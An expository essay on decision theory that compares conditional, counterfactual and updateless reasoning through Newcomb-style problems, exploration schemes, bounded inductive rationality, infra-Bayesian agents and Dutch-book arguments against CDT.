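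In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p is consistent, and the best is p = 0, which means always taking the $10. Forgetting does no harm here, because the bills are worth the same whoever takes them. According to Leong, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten what it will do.

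Forgetting can do harm when later choices matter. Leong adds a second stage to the transparent-box problem. Someone who takes one box is then offered either $1,000 or $2,000, and someone who takes both is offered either nothing or $10 million. An agent who knows that he maximizes money knows he will choose the $10 million if he takes both boxes. If he forgets that he maximizes money, some of the two-boxers he imagines will choose nothing, so two-boxing no longer has a definite value. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all the choices. The best policy is then to take both boxes and the $10 million.

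The method's main weakness is that it has no general rule for what to erase. For example, the owner of the dividing program knows that it and the last-digit program both returned "cooperate" and that they never disagree. She has two consistent ways to work out what "defect" would have won. If she erases both outputs and keeps the fact that the programs always agree, defecting wins $1. If she erases her own program's output and the fact that they always agree, defecting wins $3. Leong describes his scheme as informal and says that the imagined program must resemble the real one in ways he has not yet specified.

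### When an action is only a sign of good fortune

Conditioning can also lead an agent to choose an action because it is good news, even if it does no good. Suppose an agent must go left or right without knowing which of two worlds it is in:

| | Poor world | Rich world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Going left pays | 10 | 100 |
| Going right pays | 5 | 100 |
| What agents there do | Go left 99% of the time | Go right 99% of the time |

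Going right is never better, because it yields less in the poor world and the same in the rich one. But the agent also has to consider what it can infer about the world from its action.

The probability that the agent is in the rich world and goes right is 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.099. The probability that it is in the poor world and goes right by a slip is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. Given that it goes right, it is therefore in the rich world with probability 0.099/0.108, or about 92%, which makes going right worth about 92.1. Given that it goes left, it is almost certainly in the poor world, and going left is worth about 10.1, so the agent goes right.

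An agent that keeps the probabilities of the worlds fixed would value going left at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100, or 19, and going right at 14.5. These are also the average amounts that agents would win if they always went left or always went right. Conditioning has picked the worse policy, because going right doesn't make the world rich. (Whether other people could exploit an agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

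Followers of EDT have a standard reply to cases like this, known as the tickle defence. It comes from a story in which a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of the gene. But a person who has noticed the urge already has that evidence, and she learns nothing more about the gene from smoking. If she conditions on everything she knows about her own reasons, smoking no longer looks dangerous.

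The defence works in the example if the agent knows its inclinations perfectly. Suppose the world affects the agent's action only by giving it an inclination to go left or right, which the agent follows unless it slips. An agent that notices an inclination to go left knows it is in the poor world. Going right would be a slip, worth 5 instead of 10.

The defence is fragile, however. Suppose the agent identifies its inclination correctly only 95% of the time, and it seems to notice an inclination to go left. There are two main ways in which it might now go right:

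- It is in the poor world, has identified its inclination correctly and slips. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.00855.
- It is in the rich world, has misidentified its inclination and doesn't slip. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.00495.

The chance that the world is rich, given that the agent goes right, is therefore about 37%. Going right is worth about 39.8, compared with 10.0 for going left, so the agent still makes the wrong choice. With these payoffs, it has to identify its inclination correctly about 99.5% of the time before going left looks better.

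Knowing its own code would help the agent more. It can't see which world it is in, so a single deterministic program would receive the same input in both worlds and return the same output. If the agents in the two worlds usually do different things, they must be running different programs. Going right is good news only because the agent doesn't know which program it has. If it learns that it has the program common in the poor world, it knows that going left is worth 10 and going right 5.

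If the same program runs in both worlds, the agent's action is not correlated with which world it is in, so conditioning gives the correct values of 19 and 14.5.

The evidentialist reply therefore requires the agent to know a lot about its program, while conditioning requires it not to know what the program returns. An agent that has read its code but hasn't yet worked out the result meets both requirements. If it works out the result and then uses Leong's method, it should erase only the result, because if it also erased its knowledge of the code, going right would again be worth 92.1.

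### The unreliable calculator

Nesov, who proposed the chicken rule, devised a thought experiment about how much of our knowledge we can keep when we suppose something. A student has to say whether a complicated formula gives an even or an odd number. She has no idea, so she types it into a calculator that gives a wrong answer at random 1% of the time. It shows "even", and she writes that on her answer sheet.

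A trustworthy and very powerful being now asks her to consider the situation in which the calculator showed "odd" instead. She must decide what the being should write on the answer sheet in that situation.

One answer is "even", because the formula is the same in both situations and she is 99% sure that its value is even, so the other calculator has probably made an error. The other answer is "odd", because before she used the calculator, she would have said that if it showed "odd", the number was probably odd.

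An updateless agent answers "odd". To see why, suppose 100 copies of the student use the calculator on the same formula, and 99 see the correct answer while one sees the wrong answer. Each group decides what goes on the other group's sheets. If every student chooses the answer she saw herself, the one who saw the wrong answer makes 99 sheets wrong, and only one sheet is right. If every student chooses the answer the other group saw, 99 sheets are right.

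Nesov then made the case more extreme. Suppose the student actually used a method that is wrong only once in a trillion times, while in the imagined situation she has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten and shows the opposite answer. He held that an updateless agent must still go with the old calculator, and that even a proof would not change this, since nobody can be absolutely sure of a proof. He concluded that knowledge, even of mathematics, seems to apply only to the event that produced it.

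Another participant in the discussion used Pearl's method to question this. The value of the formula helps to determine what the calculator shows. If we set the display to "odd" by hand, we cut the arrow that leads into it, and the display is no longer evidence about the formula. The student should then rely on what she already knows. The participant added that if the display were replaced by a second formula whose value matched the first's in 90% of cases, supposing a different value for the second formula would be evidence about the first.

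The disagreement is about which beliefs the student should keep. She can't condition on "odd" from her present beliefs, because she has already seen "even" and gives "odd" a probability of zero, so she first has to erase what she saw. If she also erases what she learned from it about the formula, she conditions on "odd" and answers "odd", but if she keeps her belief about the formula, she answers "even". This is the same difficulty as in the owner's question about the dividing program, and conditioning alone doesn't resolve it.

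### Agents that predict their own actions

Two papers from 2025 study idealized agents that predict their own actions and condition on them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call these embedded Bayesian agents. Such an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a list, and each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The agent works out what it would expect on learning that it takes each action, and chooses the best plan. It then updates its beliefs on the action it took and what it observes afterwards.

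The main results depend on two assumptions:

- The agent gives every possible action and history a probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty, and it ensures that the agent can always condition.
- The agent gives the true universe, including its own actual behaviour, a probability above zero. This is called a grain of truth.

Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions almost certainly approach the truth as it gains experience. Experience can also correct the mistake about the rich world if the agent faces the same choice there repeatedly. It goes right, receives 5, learns that it is in the poor world and goes left from then on. An agent that chooses only once can't correct the mistake this way.

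Meulemans and colleagues also show how conditioning can lead two identical agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even if they don't know they are identical. The agents play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent should cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be an exact copy.

Suppose each agent starts with a 20% probability that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's program as a random draw from a large collection. At first both defect. Each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies, because two unrelated programs would often act differently. If half the programs in the collection would defect in the first round, the probability that they are copies rises to 33% after one round. If 30% would defect in both of the first two rounds, it rises to 45%, and if 20% would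 defect in all of the first three, it rises to 56%. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on.

If instead 30% of the programs in the collection always defect against a defector, the probability the agents assign to facing a copy never rises above about 45%, and they defect forever. Two identical agents can therefore cooperate or defect depending only on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for starting with a high probability of a copy, because a universe that contains the same agent twice is simpler to describe than one that contains two different agents.

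An agent can also cooperate for the wrong reason. In another of their examples, each agent thinks its surroundings may be a mechanism that copies its action. This hypothesis is false, since the other player chooses independently, but the agent's predictions still come true and it still cooperates. Success is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood why its action and the other player's are correlated.

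A further result is that when agents are also uncertain about how their actions lead to rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be stable, however bad they are. This can happen because agents may never correct false beliefs about actions they don't take. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that changing its routine would be catastrophic, so it never changes the routine and never sees evidence against the belief. All its predictions about what actually happens are correct, but it is wrong about the alternatives, which it needs to know about to choose well.

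A grain of truth is also hard to guarantee. If we add an agent's actual behaviour to its list of hypotheses, its beliefs change, so its behaviour may change too, and the new behaviour may not be on the list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some lists avoid this problem, but no real computer could run their construction.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what can go wrong without this guarantee. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers a vast class of environments that programs can describe and gives simpler ones more weight. It predicts only its observations and takes its actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence.

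Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn a simple environment in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action. This can happen because a hypothesis in joint AIXI that predicts every observation correctly can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly. The original AIXI doesn't have this problem, because this environment is one of its hypotheses and it doesn't have to predict the actions.

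Rescaling the agent's predictions removes part of the problem. Joint AIXI's distribution assigns some probability to the sequence ending. If the agent rescales its predictions at each step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

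The failure also depends on the pessimistic assumption that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because Joint AIXI's choices are too complex for any of its own hypotheses to describe. No program could produce the action sequences that cause the failure, and nobody has proved whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

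## Estimating actions the program is almost certain not to take

Meulemans and colleagues assume that their agents give every action a nonzero probability, which avoids dividing by zero. The conditional value of a rare action is then defined but may still be badly wrong. As an agent learns how it behaves, it becomes nearly certain that it won't take the actions it considers poor. The remaining probability may come mostly from malfunctions.

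Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors every day. The reward is 5 for going left and 10 for going right without a fault. The robot expects to go left, and it thinks it would go right only if a steering fault threw it against the right-hand wall. The fault has a probability of 0.1% and gives a reward of 0. If the robot assumes that it goes right, it concludes that the fault occurred, so it values going right at 0. It values going left at 5, so it goes left.

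Unlike the five-and-ten problem, this example involves no mistaken proof. The robot is correct that it gets 0 on the rare days when the fault occurs, but it never finds out what it would get by going right on purpose. If an engineer repairs the steering, the probability of going right falls to zero and the robot has no estimate for that action.

The same effect can reverse the result of the Newcomb calculation in the previous section. The agent's probability of one-boxing made no difference there because we assumed that she would take one box only if her program returned "one box". Suppose instead that she is almost certain it returns "two boxes", and thinks she would take one box only if her hand slipped. If it did slip, a predictor who ran her program would still have left the opaque box empty. The box is full only if the predictor tossed a coin and it came up in her favour, which has probability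 0.1. One-boxing is therefore worth $100,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so she takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT would.

### Exploring at random

The simplest remedy is to make the robot explore by taking the corridor it doesn't prefer on a random 1% of days. It now goes right with probability 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.011, and most of this comes from exploration, which gives a reward of 10. Going right is therefore worth 0.01 × 10 / 0.011, or about 9.1, so the robot switches to the right-hand corridor. From then on it explores the left one, which reduces its average reward by 0.01 × 5, or 0.05 a day.

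With these payoffs, exploration leads the robot to prefer going right only if the exploration rate is higher than the 0.1% fault rate. If the robot explored on only 0.05% of days, it would value going right at about 3.3 and continue to prefer left.

Some actions are too dangerous to explore. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that if an agent had a button that destroyed the world, forced exploration would eventually make it press the button. With a 1% chance of pressing it each day, the agent would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100 days.

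Exploration also gives misleading results if someone treats exploratory actions differently. If a prankster removes the reward from the right-hand corridor whenever the robot explores it, every trial yields 0. The robot therefore keeps going left, although it would get 10 if it went right out of preference. A robot that preferred right from the start would get 10 almost every day and have no reason to change. Demski calls a case like this unfortunate, but he is more troubled by problems where an agent fails no matter what it believes at the start.

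A predictor can have the same effect without intending to. Suppose she knows which choice an agent prefers in Newcomb's problem but can't foresee when it will explore. If the agent prefers two boxes, she leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets nothing when it explores by taking only that box. The agent therefore learns that one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, which confirms its preference.

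Demski would rather have agents explore only when they expect the information to be worth more than the reward they give up to get it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that going right on purpose yields 10 and an 80% chance that it yields 0. Trying it once yields 2 on average, 3 less than going left. But if the robot will face the same choice on 100 later days, there is a 20% chance that the trial will let it get 5 more on each of them. That is worth 100 on average, so the trial is worthwhile. The same agent would not press the button if it thought pressing it was too risky.

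This calculation needs an estimate of the utility of going right on purpose, but conditioning gave the robot an estimate only for going right by accident. Demski proposes the method for agents that have counterfactual beliefs as well as conditional ones. The method also gives an agent no reason to explore when it will face a choice only once.

### Exploring at an early stage

If the problem is that a predictor can't foresee exploration, the agent could make its exploration predictable. *Predictable Exploration* describes how an agent that uses logical induction could do this. The agent uses the logical inductor's market prices at an early stage of its reasoning to decide whether to explore, so anyone who can run the market that far can work out the decision.

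Such estimates are useful in *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem discussed on the online forum LessWrong. The agent has much more computing time than the predictor, so it can simulate her reasoning and find out whether she filled the opaque box. Whatever it discovers, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but she can work out that it will reason this way, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent that she expects to take only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

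If the agent explores at random, the predictor can't tell when it will take one box, so the agent finds the box empty when it does. If an early stage of the agent's reasoning decides when to explore, the predictor can foresee this and fill the box. The agent then has evidence that one-boxing goes with the $1,000,000. But by the time the agent acts, that stage has finished and the agent knows whether it will explore. One of its two actions again has a probability close to zero, so the conditional value of that action is undefined or depends on cases where the program malfunctions.

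*Predictable Exploration* therefore suggests choosing in two stages. The agent uses the early prices to choose a policy, and the policy later determines its action. In this problem, the agent could choose in the early stage to take one box whatever the simulation shows. The predictor could foresee that policy and fill the box.

The disadvantage of choosing a policy early is that the agent knows less, and if it chooses too soon, it relies on poor estimates. But if it waits too long, the predictor can't follow its reasoning. An early choice also has no effect on a predictor whose forecast doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

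### Judging agents by their counterfactuals

Another framework lets agents use any method of estimation and evaluates them by their results. In each round, the agent gives a probability distribution over outcomes for every action. It usually takes the action with the highest expected value, but in a small proportion of rounds it must take a random one. An observer can check only the distribution for the action the agent takes. A successful agent earns a lot and gives accurate probabilities for the outcomes of the actions it takes.

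The robot does badly by this standard because it estimates a reward of 0 for going right but gets 10 whenever it explores. It can do better by using accurate probabilities for its actions and their outcomes, along with an observation about the current round, which may reveal whether it is about to explore.

If the robot ignores the observation, every action has a positive probability, so it can estimate each action's value by conditioning. But it then misses anything else it could learn from the observation, for example that the right-hand corridor is flooded. If it uses the observation, it may learn that it is not about to explore, and some actions again have a probability of zero. The framework gives a way to identify a good solution to this problem, but it doesn't provide one.

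The framework also relies on exploration even when the agent chooses only once. Trying an action that looks worse can provide useful information in a long series of choices, but in a single choice it only keeps the action's probability above zero. An agent that hasn't finished deliberating is already unsure what it will do. Using that uncertainty would be less artificial, but the framework doesn't explain how.

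### Conditional probability without the ratio formula

People can have beliefs conditional on an event with a probability of zero. If a dart lands at a random point on a metre rule, the probability that it lands exactly on the 25 cm or 75 cm mark is zero. But given that it landed on one of them, each seems equally likely. Partly because of cases like this, some philosophers treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. They still accept the ratio formula wherever it doesn't involve dividing by zero.

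This is of limited help to the robot. The dart case has a natural answer because the two marks are alike. If the robot's steering works perfectly, going right may now have a conditional value, but the robot has no comparable reason to choose 0, 10 or any other number. If the fault has a probability of 0.1%, the ratio formula still applies and gives 0.

Demski considers abandoning the formula even where it applies and using conditional bets, which return the stake if their condition fails. For example, a bet that the robot gets 10 given that it goes right would pay $1 if it went right and got 10, and nothing if it went right and got less. If the robot went left, everyone would get their money back.

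Traders in logical induction can already construct a conditional bet from ordinary shares, but its price follows the ratio formula. If someone proves that going right doesn't pay 10, the price falls to zero. Demski wants a new kind of conditional bet whose price doesn't have to change in response to such proofs. Experience would correct the price instead, because anyone who bet against the robot getting 10 would lose money when it went right and got 10.

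But if the robot never goes right, every trader gets a refund and nothing corrects a bad price. Demski therefore thinks the agent would most likely still need the chicken rule, which makes it take any action it has ruled out. He had not worked out the new bets in detail.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without estimates for untaken actions. Their agent faces a series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward is defined only for the option it takes. It considers a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions:

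- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round:

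1. Each hypothesis has an account, and the agent pays a small allowance into it.
2. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
3. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its own estimate.
4. The agent deducts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward.

Suppose the robot uses this method, with its payoffs divided by 10 so that going right yields 1 and going left yields 0.5. One hypothesis recommends left and promises 0.5, which is what it delivers. Another recommends right and promises 0.9. When the second hypothesis has saved slightly more than 0.5, it wins the auction, pays its balance and receives 1. It can then win the next round, so the robot keeps going right. The steering fault doesn't affect the estimate, because the robot has learned the value of going right by doing so on purpose.

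If going right gave a reward of 0, the second hypothesis would lose its balance in every test and have to save up again. The allowance shrinks over time, so the tests become rarer. With Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance, a robot that tested right in round 1,000 could test it again around rounds 1,650 and 2,700. The robot would never stop testing, but the average reward it lost per round by testing would approach zero. But this method doesn't protect an agent from fatal actions, because the agent would also test a hypothesis that predicted a high reward for pressing Demski's button.

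In Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and estimates a reward of $1,000,000 is correct in every test that the predictor foresees. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an easily identified option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, the agent will eventually average at least that amount, so here it learns to take one box. The auction needs no randomness, so anyone who can run the agent's program can foresee the tests. A predictor with too little computing time to do this may leave the box empty during a test, and then the result no longer applies.

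Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a choice between two options. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose, and therefore that the other was worth more. So no agent can know the value of both options and always choose the better one. An agent that holds auctions learns to choose A almost every time, because B pays nothing whenever it chooses B.

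Researchers who study repeated choice usually judge an agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned from a better alternative. An agent that chooses A has a regret of 0.5, although it could never have collected the 1 from B. Reducing regret can even mean earning less. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent earns 0.75 a round by always taking the first option and 0.25 by always taking the second. But the agent that always takes the first has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have given it 1, while the agent that always takes the second has no regret.

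The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't apply to a single unfamiliar choice. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory guarantees each of them only the $1 average that it could secure by defecting.

### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach also lets an agent use hypotheses that leave much of the world undescribed. The 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the approach as a remedy for cases where the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Brittany Gelb's 2025 introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the same motivation.

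An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that aren't assigned probabilities of being correct. The agent finds the lowest average reward each policy could get under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest. For example, the robot could adopt the hypothesis that going right gives an average reward of at least 9, without assuming anything about going left. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses of this kind, which predict the results of only one recommended action in each situation.

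The agent also has an unusual way of updating its beliefs. Suppose it will see a fair coin toss and has two models of what follows:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tails pays | 0 | 10 |
| Playing safe after heads pays | 4 | 4 |
| Gambling after heads pays | 10 | 2 |

Before the toss, planning to play safe is worth 2 under the first model and 7 under the second, so its worst case is 2. Planning to gamble is worth 5 under one model and 6 under the other, so its worst case is 5 and the agent plans to gamble. If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about tails, the worst case is 4 for playing safe and 2 for gambling, so it abandons its plan. An infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps the value of tails under each model, which is 0 in the first and 5 in the second, and adds it to the value of what happens after heads. The worst case is still 2 for playing safe and 5 for gambling,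 so it gambles as planned.

Kosoy argues that infra-Bayesian agents can learn to get the best payoffs in many repeated problems like Newcomb's. The problems must meet a condition called pseudocausality, which excludes payoffs that depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Leong's transparent-box problem violates this condition because a two-boxer never sees the money.

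Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, show how an agent can learn to plan for the worst case. Their agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the outcome. A fixed rule limits the average outcomes that each action can have, and in every round an adversary can choose any distribution that the rule allows. The agent doesn't know the rule. In its simplest form, their method works as follows:

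1. Use past results to work out which average outcomes are plausible for each action.
2. If there is an action with no plausible outcomes yet, choose it.
3. Otherwise, choose the action whose worst plausible outcome is best.
4. Repeat the chosen action many times and average the results. If the average is not among the plausible outcomes, widen the range to include it.

The range of plausible outcomes starts out narrow, so the agent is too optimistic about the worst case and tries unfamiliar actions without exploring at random. It may never learn the whole rule, but it loses nothing by not learning about outcomes the adversary never uses. In these problems, an action has no effect on later rounds, so no trial can do lasting harm. When lasting harm is possible, the agent needs some assurance that it can recover from a bad trial. Kosoy wrote in the discussion of Demski's essay that the absence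 of traps, or mistakes the agent can't recover from, is clearly enough to make learning possible.

Kosoy and Pathak compare the agent's earnings with the best amount that someone who knew the rule could guarantee, not with what another action would have earned in a particular round. With a more refined method, the total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. The method's running time stays reasonable as problems grow, but it works only for a special class of rules. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no fast method can solve them unless P = NP.

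In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working prototype of an infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only single-step choices with a few possible outcomes and a few hypotheses. In a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. However, they gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to estimate the value of an action it had never tried.

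Aryal and colleagues' trap experiment is a better test of unfamiliar actions. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better option also has some chance of losing 1,000. They compared an infra-Bayesian agent, which planned for both safe and risky worlds without assigning them probabilities, with ordinary agents that did.

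When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. An ordinary agent that started with the correct probability and always chose the option with the highest expected value did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6, equal to the loss from choosing the worse option 99 times. An ordinary agent with the correct probability lost only 0.4, equal to the loss from choosing it once.

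## Whether counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree

Conditioning gives poor estimates for actions that an agent almost never takes. But even when the agent might well take either action, so that each has a definite conditional value, followers of CDT think this value can be the wrong one to act on. In Newcomb's problem, they hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, while conditioning does not. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) points out that wherever causal probabilities differ from conditional ones, some payoffs make CDT and conditioning recommend different actions.

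### What to hold fixed about a coin

The LessWrong contributor Nisan gave a simple example of the problem. You guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. Would guessing tails have changed the result?

Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But suppose you also keep a record of whether your guess was right, and you hold that record fixed instead of the coin. Then if you had guessed tails, that guess would also have been wrong, so the coin would have landed heads.

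This second answer is silly, but the probabilities don't show why. Each of the four combinations of guess and result has a probability of 1/4, so whichever side you guess, the coin lands heads half the time and your guess is right half the time. The probabilities therefore give no reason to hold fixed how the coin lands rather than whether you guess right.

Nisan calls a counterfactual "thin" if one can read it off the probabilities alone. Roughly, one finds a quantity that is independent of the choice and determines the outcome when combined with it, then holds that quantity fixed and changes the choice. The coin and the record both qualify as such a quantity. A "thick" counterfactual includes a reason for preferring one of them, such as the knowledge that guesses don't affect coins. Pearl's diagrams give thick counterfactuals. Nisan wrote that nobody had formalized a thick counterfactual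 for logical uncertainty, where logical induction provides only the probabilities.

Thin counterfactuals can disagree about a particular toss, but they agree on average. Before the toss, both methods give a 50% chance of heads if you guess tails, as does conditioning. This holds in general because the quantity each method holds fixed has the same probabilities whatever you choose.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, whether the prediction is right is independent of the agent's choice, so holding it fixed gives the same values as conditioning. The contents of the opaque box are correlated with the choice, because the box is probably full given one-boxing and probably empty given two-boxing. A follower of CDT who holds the contents fixed therefore needs a thick counterfactual, and a reason to trust it when it differs from the conditional probabilities.

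### The probability of a conditional

Counterfactual and conditional estimates would agree if the probability of "if I take one box, the opaque box is full" always equalled the conditional probability that the box is full given that I take one box. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, David Lewis suggested something like this in a textbook he abandoned in 1969. Lewis later refuted the idea in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976).

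According to *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*, his proof makes two main assumptions. One is that the probability of "if A then B" equals the probability of B given A. The other is that when people learn something, their new probabilities are their old ones conditional on what they learned. As Lewis stresses in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, the claim he refutes is universal: the equality is supposed to hold for every set of probabilities. Writing "A → B" for the conditional, the proof goes as follows:

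1. Since B is either true or false, P(A → B) = P(A → B given B) × P(B) + P(A → B given not B) × P(not B).
2. Suppose someone learns B. She is now certain of B, so her probability of B given A is 1. By assumption, her probability of A → B is also 1. Therefore P(A → B given B) = 1.
3. Suppose she learns that B is false. Her probability of B given A is now 0, so P(A → B given not B) = 0.
4. Substituting these values into line 1 gives P(A → B) = P(B).
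5. But P(A → B) was supposed to equal P(B given A), so P(B given A) = P(B).

The proof requires A to be possible whether or not B is true. In the earlier example of a fair die, let A be "the number is even" and B be "the number is six". P(B given A) is 1/3 and P(B) is 1/6, so line 5, which equates them, is false. The equality fails whenever A is evidence for or against B.

Philosophers still disagree about how widely such results apply. Alan Hájek later offered a proof that even if someone's probabilities satisfy the equality at first, they may no longer do so after a rational change of belief. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024), in *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals*, reply that he counts too many changes of belief as rational.

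An agent can still condition despite Lewis's proof. To find the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, she divides one probability by another, without needing a sentence whose probability equals the result. Followers of CDT can also avoid relying on conditional sentences. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, base CDT on counterfactual supposition, which they distinguish from belief in a counterfactual sentence. The proof is also compatible with the two estimates being equal on a particular occasion, such as just before a choice.

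Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT one of its classic formulations, proved that the estimates are equal in one important case. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out the proof. Let "a > s" mean that if the agent did a, s would result. Then:

P(a > s given a) = P((a > s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s given a)

The middle step assumes that if the agent does a, then "a > s" is true exactly when s is true. So her probability for "a > s" given that she does a equals her probability for s given that she does a.

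Fusco applies this to an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion causes both murderous urges and bad aim. Mary thinks she probably doesn't have it, so she is fairly confident that she would hit him if she shot. But if she learned that she was going to shoot, she would conclude that she probably had the lesion and would miss.

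Egan thinks Mary should use the lower probability and not shoot, although he thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper's proof shows that EDT uses the lower probability, so an agent who always uses it will take one box in Newcomb's problem. Fusco shows that the same thing happens in Lewis's version of CDT, where the counterfactuals are about chances instead of definite outcomes. A follower of CDT must evaluate each action without treating it as evidence if her estimates are to differ from EDT's.

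### Selling a bet and buying it back

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. For example, someone who assigns 60% to rain and 60% to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

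Demski argues that an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ is open to a similar trick. Take a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box. The opaque box contains $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw one-boxing, and otherwise nothing. A CDT agent hasn't finished deliberating and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will take one box. Conditional on one-boxing, it expects $10. But its counterfactual estimate for one-boxing is only $1, because it thinks there is a 10% chance that the box is full. A bookie can exploit the difference:

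1. Just before the choice, the bookie offers a bet for 20 cents. If the agent takes one box, the bookie will pay it whatever it finds there minus $1 (so if the box is empty, the agent owes him $1). If it takes both boxes, the bet is void.
2. The agent treats its coming choice like any other uncertain event. It calculates that the bet is worth 10% of $9, or 90 cents, and buys it.
3. As the agent chooses, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 10 cents.
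4. When the agent considers taking both boxes, the bet is worthless, because it will be void. When it considers taking one box, it uses its counterfactual estimate of $1, so the bet is worth $1 minus $1, which is also nothing. Either way, selling the bet gains 10 cents.
5. The agent sells. It has lost 10 cents and has nothing to show for it.

The bookie doesn't need to know what the agent will choose, since he uses only the agent's own estimates. If the counterfactual estimate were higher, he would reverse the bet. FDT also uses counterfactuals, so the argument applies to it wherever its estimates differ from the conditional ones.

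*Dutch-Booking CDT*, which presents an earlier form of the argument, notes that the agent's possible loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the agent gave one-boxing a probability of 0.1%, the bet would be worth only about a cent. If the probability were zero, the agent would pay nothing for the bet. A follower of CDT who is certain she will take both boxes can therefore keep her opinion about what one box would have paid. Demski accepts this but thinks realistic agents are rarely certain what they will do.

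The argument also assumes that the bets leave everything else unchanged. But someone who holds a bet on one-boxing might take one box to win it. Demski answers that the bookie can make the bets too small to affect the choice, for example by dividing every amount by a thousand.

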